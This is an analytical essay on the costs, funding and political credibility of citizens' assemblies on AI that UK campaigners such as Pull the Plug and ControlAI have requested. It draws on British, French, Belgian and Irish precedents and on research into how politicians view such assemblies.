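If the government pays for an assembly, campaigners lose no money. The £800,000 the Cabinet Office spent on its digital ID panel would not otherwise have gone to ControlAI. In France, the money for the climate convention was part of the budget of the Economic, Social and Environmental Council, according to the Assemblée nationale, so it competed with the council's other work. A minister should compare the cost of an assembly with the cost of the policy it considers. The Office for Budget Responsibility had estimated that digital ID would cost £1.8 billion, more than 2,000 times as much as the panel.

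Charitable funding for an assembly may reduce what campaigns receive, depending on the donor. Foundations paid 77 per cent of the cost of Climate Assembly UK, and one of them exists to fund work on climate, so PauseAI would never have received its money. The organisers of an assembly on AI would probably approach donors who care about AI, some of whom already hear from PauseAI and ControlAI. PauseAI Global lists competition for donors among the ways its growth could do harm, and it tries to attract donors who would not otherwise support AI safety. An assembly might also attract new donors, because a foundation interested in democratic reform could be willing to fund one but not a march for a pause. Funding an assembly with money from a campaign's backers would also invite doubts about the result.

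The third option is to lobby the government to pay for an assembly. Lobbying is cheap but may fail. If one advocate worked on it for a year, at a cost of £100,000, with a 20 per cent chance of success, campaigners would spend an average of £500,000 for each assembly they obtained, almost as much as Climate Assembly UK cost. With a 50 per cent chance, the average would be £200,000. A government assembly is worth more to campaigners than a private one, though they would have less control over the question.

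### Joining assemblies that others pay for

Campaigners can also contribute to an assembly without funding it. In February 2025 the French organisation Missions Publiques announced an international coalition to hold citizens' assemblies on AI, in partnership with Stanford and Yale. An appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum then urged people in AI safety to get involved quickly. It warned that most of the assemblies outside Britain and the United States would probably say little about catastrophic risk, and that decision-makers might then treat the subject as unimportant.

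The appeal asked funders to reconsider paying for videos and documentaries in several languages, so that some future members would already have heard of the risks. It asked researchers to speak in public more often, because members can sometimes request a speaker and will think of someone they have seen on television. It also called for specialists in handling disagreement to help the organisers. It warned supporters against flooding the assemblies with applications or trying to make every session about safety.

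Speaking to an assembly is much better value than broadcasting to the public if the aim is to inform the members. Britain has roughly 55 million adults, so a video watched by a million of them would reach about two members of a 100-person assembly. An expert who addresses the assembly reaches all 100 for a few days' work. The video might still be worth making for its other viewers.

### Cheaper formats

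Bilhac suggests cutting the cost of French conventions by limiting them to five or six sessions, holding some sessions online and negotiating better prices for travel and hotels.

Moving every session of the French climate convention online would have saved at most 28 per cent of its listed costs, the share that went on travel, hotels, meals and logistics. Online assemblies still need facilitators for small groups. Organisers would also have to provide laptops, better connections or quiet rooms to members who lack them, or lose those members. Members would miss the conversations over lunch, in which someone who fears AI and someone who uses it all day might come to trust each other. Combining online and in-person sessions, as the digital ID panel did, keeps some of those conversations but still requires some spending on hotels.

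Fewer sessions would save money on facilitation too. Cutting the French convention from eight sessions (including the final one) to six would have saved about 14 per cent, if facilitation, travel and members' pay had all fallen in proportion. But an assembly on AI would struggle to cover its subject in less time unless its question were narrow. Members who only have to decide how long the AI Security Institute may delay a release don't need separate sessions on copyright, jobs and data centres.

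## Do officials find activists who ask for assemblies credible?

When activists ask a minister for a citizens' assembly on AI, the minister knows they already have strong opinions about AI. They march against data centres or for a pause in AI development, and then ask the minister to let 100 members of the public decide.

A sceptical minister will assume that activists who ask for an assembly expect it to agree with them. If they believe that anyone who hears the evidence will want strict limits, an assembly looks like a quicker route to those limits than persuading 650 MPs. The statement that accompanied the February march would strengthen this suspicion. It called for a global pause on frontier research as well as binding assemblies, according to MLex's *Back stronger AI safeguards and 'democratic control,' campaigners urge UK govt* (2026), so the campaigners seemed to have chosen a policy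 before asking for an assembly.

A sympathetic minister will notice that campaigners who ask for an assembly give up the control they have over a petition. The assembly might tell the country to build AI faster, and the campaigners would have helped give that answer its authority. This could easily happen, since the members of the Swiss assembly ended up liking AI more. Asking for a pause in the meantime needn't count against the campaigners either, because it doesn't prejudge the assembly's answer, just as a judge can stop a developer from demolishing a house before deciding who owns it.

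Campaigners can expect an assembly to agree with them and still be willing to lose. Opposition parties call for elections when they are ahead in the polls, and voters don't consider this dishonest as long as the parties accept defeat. An official therefore needs to know whether the campaigners would interfere with the assembly and what they would do if it went against them, rather than what they expect it to decide.

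### Signs of good faith

Officials can't observe motives, but they can observe how an assembly is set up.

| | Reassuring | Suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the question? | A group that includes opponents of the campaign | The campaign alone |
| Who picks the experts? | Independent organisers, with a panel from several sides checking the list | People who want a particular result |
| Who pays? | Named funders with no say over the design | Funders whose names or conditions are secret |
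| What if the campaign loses? | It promised before the lottery to accept an unwelcome result | It has promised nothing, or praises assemblies only when they agree with it |

Some of these signs are easier to fake than others. A promise to accept the result is weak evidence of sincerity, because insincere groups can easily make it too. To take invented numbers, suppose a minister thinks a group is as likely to be sincere as insincere. If 90 per cent of sincere groups and 70 per cent of insincere ones would make the promise, hearing it should raise his estimate that the group is sincere only from 50 to 56 per cent. If 80 per cent of sincere groups but only 20 per cent of insincere ones would let their opponents help choose the speakers, seeing a group do so should raise his estimate from 50 to 80 per cent.

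Advocates of public participation can run a panel and still give it some independence. Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Progress Update* (2023) describes an advisory group that helped refine the questions and suggested sessions and experts. Hopkins Van Mil, a specialist firm, helped deliver the panel, and an outside evaluator assessed the process.

Extinction Rebellion UK's own rules are also stricter than its reputation might suggest. Its guide for supporters, *Citizens' Assemblies*, says that an independent specialist organisation should run an assembly. *Learn More* recommends that a lottery select every member and that, ideally, everyone eligible could receive an invitation. But the group's advice on publicity is less neutral, because it promotes a particular kind of result in advance. *Tips for talking about Citizens' Assemblies* suggests telling people that assemblies can find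 solutions that benefit "the many, rather than the few".

Assemble's House of the People falls short of those standards. Half of the members at its first sitting came from Assemble's own local assemblies, according to Byline Times' *‘House of the People’ Citizens’ Assembly Provides Alternative to UK’s Far-Right Descent* (2025). The House recommended a wealth tax, an arms embargo on countries that break international law, and a law to prohibit lobbying, which might force ControlAI to close. The Canary, a left-wing news site, lists Just Stop Oil, Greenpeace and Extinction Rebellion among the groups that supported the resulting charter. A wealth tax is popular in Britain, so a neutral assembly might have recommended one too, but a minister can't tell whether this one did so because of the evidence or because of how its members were chosen.

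### The British citizens' assembly on AI of 2026

By 2 December 2026, Pull the Plug's home page was advertising a discussion of the "democratic people's mandate" arising from "the UK's first major Citizens' Assembly on AI". There is no public account of that assembly, so readers cannot judge it by the signs above.

Pull The Plug does not say on its home page who convened or funded the assembly, how its members were chosen, which experts they heard or what they recommended. There also appears to be no news report about the assembly, announcement from a convener or response from a minister or MP. It isn't clear whether the assembly has finished, although Pull The Plug invites people to have their say on the results.

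Pull the Plug may have organised the assembly it is advertising, but there is little evidence that it did. The same page still says that the group "will" set up an assembly if ministers prefer to listen to lobbyists, which, taken literally, means that it hasn't done so and that somebody else convened this one. But the page also says that the site is under construction, so that sentence may be out of date.

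None of the known British events fits the description well:

- The House of the People had its second sitting on 19–22 February 2026, a week before the march. Nothing published connects that sitting with an assembly on AI.
- The University of Edinburgh's meeting in the spring was about AI and data, but its 99 participants were stakeholders, not people chosen by lottery, and they met for one day.
- The government's digital ID panel was a real citizens' assembly in all but name, but on a different subject.
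- The People's Panel on AI had only 11 members and met in 2023.

The organisers may be saving the results for the march on 5 December, as charities often do with reports. If so, they could answer most of these questions in one document. The Swiss organisers did this in EPFL's *Citizens Assembly AI 2025*. Without the figures they published there, critics could not point out that the final group had too few graduates.

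Activists will need to defend the word "mandate" in particular. DemocracyNext, a non-profit, says in its *Impact Report 2025* that an assembly should ideally have a mandate from a public authority, meaning that somebody in power has asked for its advice. Pull the Plug uses the word for what the assembly gives to campaigners. If no authority asked for the advice, a minister can fairly reply that 100 people can't issue instructions to a government that millions elected. The Centre for Governance and Scrutiny, a charity that advises councils, warns in *Citizens assemblies deliberative democracy and neighbourhood governance* that participation can undermine trust when nobody is clear how it relates to the decision.

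Landemore wants an assembly on frontier AI to be independent of national governments as well as AI companies, so an assembly without an official convener could still be a good one. It would have less power, though, and its organisers would have to work harder to show that they were also independent of the campaigners.

### Pull the Plug's funding

In early October 2026 the *Guardian* reported that, according to Pull the Plug's own organisers, an anonymous funder who works in the AI industry backs the group. It also reported that tech insiders fund several of the campaigns against faster AI development. Formosa Deportiva, an Argentine site, carries the text of the report, and srednja.hr credits the claim about Pull the Plug to the *Guardian*.

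The report doesn't include the amount this person gives or its share of the budget. Pull the Plug's fundraiser also seeks money from members, foundations and other individuals. Fees from the group's roughly 300 members, mostly aged 20 to 40, would probably not pay for its staff of five.

The donor's job could reassure an official, because someone who earns a living from AI and pays for protests against it is acting against their own financial interest, much like the researchers who resign from AI companies with a warning. Anonymity may protect the donor from being fired. But an outsider can't rule out that the donor works for one company and hopes protests will hurt another, or cares mainly about extinction and wants an assembly that discusses little else.

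Funding matters more for an assembly than for a march, because people expect a march's backers to agree with it, while an assembly's backers should have no influence over its conclusions. If the same donor also paid for the assembly on AI, which nobody has reported, the organisers would have to show that the money came without conditions. The foundations that helped to pay for Climate Assembly UK did so under their own names. In the Swiss survey, only 10 per cent of respondents trusted technology companies, while 42 per cent trusted the Swiss authorities, so a secret donor from the industry would help critics on both sides to discredit the assembly.

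Pull the Plug could reduce the problem by publishing the amount and terms of the donation and letting an auditor or the assembly's advisory panel confirm the donor's identity in confidence.

### What politicians think of assemblies

There appears to be no study of how officials see AI activists who ask for assemblies. The closest research is on politicians' views of assemblies in general, and most of it is from Belgium and Finland.

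For *Sortition, its advocates and its critics* (2022), Vincent Jacquet, Christoph Niessen and Min Reuchamps surveyed 124 Belgian MPs and 966 Belgian citizens. The MPs largely opposed giving people chosen by lottery more than an advisory role, although those on the left tended to accept a chamber that mixed elected and randomly selected members. Among citizens, the idea appealed most to people of lower social status who were unhappy with politics. In *Fit to govern?* (2020), Vesa Koskimaa and Lauri Rapeli similarly found that Finnish policymakers were less enthusiastic about such assemblies than the public was.

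For *More competent thus more legitimate?*, Sacha Rangoni, Camille Bedock and David Talukder interviewed Belgian MPs about their views on citizens' assemblies. Much of the MPs' reasoning was about competence. They doubted that ordinary people know enough to make policy, but recognised that assembly members learn a lot. A good learning programme can therefore win over some sceptical MPs. It won't persuade those who, like Lafont, object that only people voters can remove should make laws.

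Pull the Plug is asking for the kind of assembly that these politicians like least. An MP might reject a binding assembly on AI even if she fully trusts the group asking for it, yet accept an advisory one from a group that irritates her. But the research doesn't show how British MPs would react. Belgian politicians have more experience of assemblies, including a permanent one in Ostbelgien, and the MPs who took part in the research may have been more interested in the subject than their colleagues.

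Politicians also get information about the public in other ways. Carolyn Hendriks and Jennifer Lees-Marshment interviewed 51 senior politicians in five English-speaking countries for *Political Leaders and Public Engagement* (2019). The politicians valued hearing from the public, but many preferred informal conversations with individuals to organised consultations. A minister who thinks he learns what people want by talking to them on trains may not see what an assembly would add.

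Governments of the right and the left have started assemblies about equally often, according to University of Westminster research cited in DemNext's *Where can I learn more about Citizens’ Assemblies?* In Ireland, a parliamentary committee on AI has recommended a citizens' assembly on AI policy and ethics, according to Irish Legal News' *Call for citizens’ assembly on AI policy and ethics*. It was one of 85 recommendations, so it may not be a priority, but the committee didn't need pressure from activists to make it. Ireland's politicians have seen assemblies work, and some have been members. The Constitutional Convention of 2012–14 consisted of 66 citizens, 33 politicians and a chair, and its support for same-sex marriage led to a successful referendum.

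Britain could try something similar. Carnegie UK, a foundation, has published four blueprints for building citizen panels into the country's legislatures. MPs would then request the advice themselves instead of getting it from a campaign, which should make them more willing to listen. The drawback for campaigners is that MPs might never choose AI as the subject.

### Would voters reward a minister who agreed?

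A minister will also consider how the rest of the public would react. In *Catching the 'Deliberative Wave'?* (2023), Saskia Goldberg and André Bächtiger asked about 2,000 Germans how legitimate they found imaginary citizens' forums with varying features. Respondents preferred advisory forums to those with binding powers. They also liked large forums with clear majorities, and above all forums that reached the conclusion they wanted.

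The preference for advice over binding decisions is a problem for Pull the Plug, which presents binding assemblies as a way to return power to the public. And if people judge any assembly mainly by whether they agree with its conclusion, the careful lottery and balanced speakers will persuade fewer opponents than supporters hope.

In *Can the use of minipublics backfire?* (2023), Lisa van Dijk and Jonas Lefevere gave 3,102 Belgians different accounts of how a government had made a decision. Compared with when politicians decided alone, people supported the government more if it adopted all of an advisory assembly's recommendations and less if it ignored them. A minister who expects to reject an assembly's advice is therefore safer not asking for it. The risk of losing support gives campaigners leverage once an assembly has reported, but it also makes a cautious minister less likely to call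 one.

Experimenters seem to have paid less attention to who organises an assembly. A useful test would describe the same assembly on AI to everyone but vary whether Parliament, a university or a protest group had organised it.

### How officials answered Extinction Rebellion

Extinction Rebellion's campaign for a climate assembly is the closest British precedent, and officials were much more receptive to the idea than to the group. In April 2019 its supporters blocked roads and bridges in central London for more than a week, and the police arrested over 1,000 people. The environment secretary, Michael Gove, met the group at the end of the month but didn't agree to its demands. The next day the House of Commons approved a Labour motion declaring a climate emergency, and in June select committees of the House commissioned Climate Assembly UK.

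The timing suggests that the protests helped, but MPs already knew about assemblies. Two Commons committees had used one in 2018 to advise them on how to pay for social care. Extinction Rebellion complained that the climate assembly fell short of its demand because it was only advisory and took the 2050 target for granted.

Ministers became ruder about Extinction Rebellion after the committees acted. In October 2019 the prime minister, Boris Johnson, called its protesters "uncooperative crusties". A year later, after activists had blockaded newspaper printing works, the home secretary, Priti Patel, described them as criminals. Climate Assembly UK had completed its work by then, and nobody in government seems to have dismissed its members because Extinction Rebellion had wanted an assembly. Having a respectable convener apparently kept the protesters' reputation from discrediting the idea.

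Other politicians supported an assembly as part of a larger bill. The climate and nature bill that Zero Hour promotes includes one, and 246 politicians backed the bill, although many probably signed for its environmental targets.

This is fairly encouraging for Pull the Plug. Some of its activists came from Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil, and a woman who helped plan the protest at the Nvidia dinner had previously glued herself to roads. Ministers may never want to appear beside them, but a select committee could still take up their proposal, probably in a weaker form and with a question the group wouldn't have chosen.

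### Labour's retreat in 2024

Even a political insider can fail to win support for citizens' assemblies. In February 2024 Sue Gray, chief of staff to the Labour leader, Keir Starmer, said that a Labour government could use them to settle difficult questions such as constitutional reform and where to build houses. She pointed to Ireland's success with assemblies and expected Whitehall to dislike the idea because civil servants would not control the result. Critics said that politicians should make such decisions themselves. Labour played down the plan within days and left it out of its manifesto that summer.

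Gray had been a senior civil servant and was about to become one of the most powerful people in government. Nobody could accuse her of wanting to overthrow the system or of using assemblies as an indirect way to get a pause in AI development. If her party dropped assemblies when she proposed them a few months before an election, then ministers could refuse Pull the Plug's request for one without distrusting the group. They may dislike being told by anyone that they can't make decisions.

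Labour has since become less wary, at least of assemblies it controls. In 2026 its ministers convened the digital ID panel, with an oversight group that included MPs, peers and civil liberties experts. That group advised on which topics the panel should discuss, according to *People's Panel on Digital ID*. But the government had already chosen the policy and wanted help with its design. Ministers would be conceding much more if they convened an assembly that could tell them to restrict a fast-growing industry.

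### What officials have said about public involvement in AI

British ministers tend to answer requests for public involvement by pointing to consultations. In autumn 2023 a parliamentarian asked the AI minister how the government planned to involve the public in questions about AI. City AM's *Why the next part of the Government’s AI safety plan* reports that the minister cited a survey with over 400 responses, a consultation that heard from over 400 people and organisations, and the events held before the Bletchley summit. The only parts of those events open to the public were question sessions on X and LinkedIn. The parliamentarian wanted citizens' assemblies and online deliberation instead. The minister's answer was vague even though the questioner was not a radical, so it can't be explained by who asked.

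Burnham's announcement of 30 November 2026 was more urgent but gave the public no larger role. According to the Prime Minister's Office, one of his four guardrails is that governments and the public should be told about the risks, but it doesn't give the public a say in what happens next.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights' proposal leaves more room for an assembly. The committee wants a new law to prohibit some uses of AI, with the details to follow a public consultation. Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* lists the development of very powerful AI systems among the things the committee would restrict. Anyone can respond to an ordinary consultation, and companies with policy staff usually write the longest responses. Campaigners could ask the committee to add a citizens' assembly to the process. Alex Sobel, who chairs the committee, already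 works with ControlAI, and a request to improve the consultation is harder to dismiss as a stunt because MPs themselves proposed it.

People whose job is to promote public participation can also gain official standing. Jeni Tennison, who runs Connected by Data, chairs a panel that advises the government on its own use of AI. *Update from the GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel* (Tennison, 2026) describes the panel as a pilot that had met twice by June. It consists of experts and deals with public services, so her appointment doesn't mean that ministers want an assembly on frontier AI. But it shows that arguing for public participation hasn't made her unwelcome in government. Pull the Plug might get further if it kept to organising the marches and someone like Tennison asked for the assembly.

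### What ControlAI's briefings can and can't tell us

ControlAI has far more experience of lobbying British politicians about AI. García Martínez's accounts of its briefings describe politicians with little time or staff to follow the subject. About half of those it briefed later signed its statement, so an unfamiliar group with an alarming message can evidently earn politicians' trust in one meeting.

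But a politician who supports the statement only takes a position and keeps all her powers, whereas one who agrees to a binding assembly promises to vote for recommendations she hasn't seen. ControlAI's success rate is therefore a poor predictor of Pull the Plug's. It would better predict support for an advisory assembly, since an MP could back one and still vote as she liked.

Campaigners could collect some evidence by asking politicians to support an advisory assembly at the end of each briefing in a series, then publishing how many agreed. A survey would be more neutral. Polling companies regularly question panels of about 100 MPs, and one company could ask a panel about support for an assembly on AI, telling half the MPs that a protest group had proposed it and the other half that a select committee had. With only 50 MPs in each half, the poll could reliably detect only a gap of about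 28 percentage points or more. It would show whether naming the protest group greatly reduces support, but could easily miss a smaller effect.
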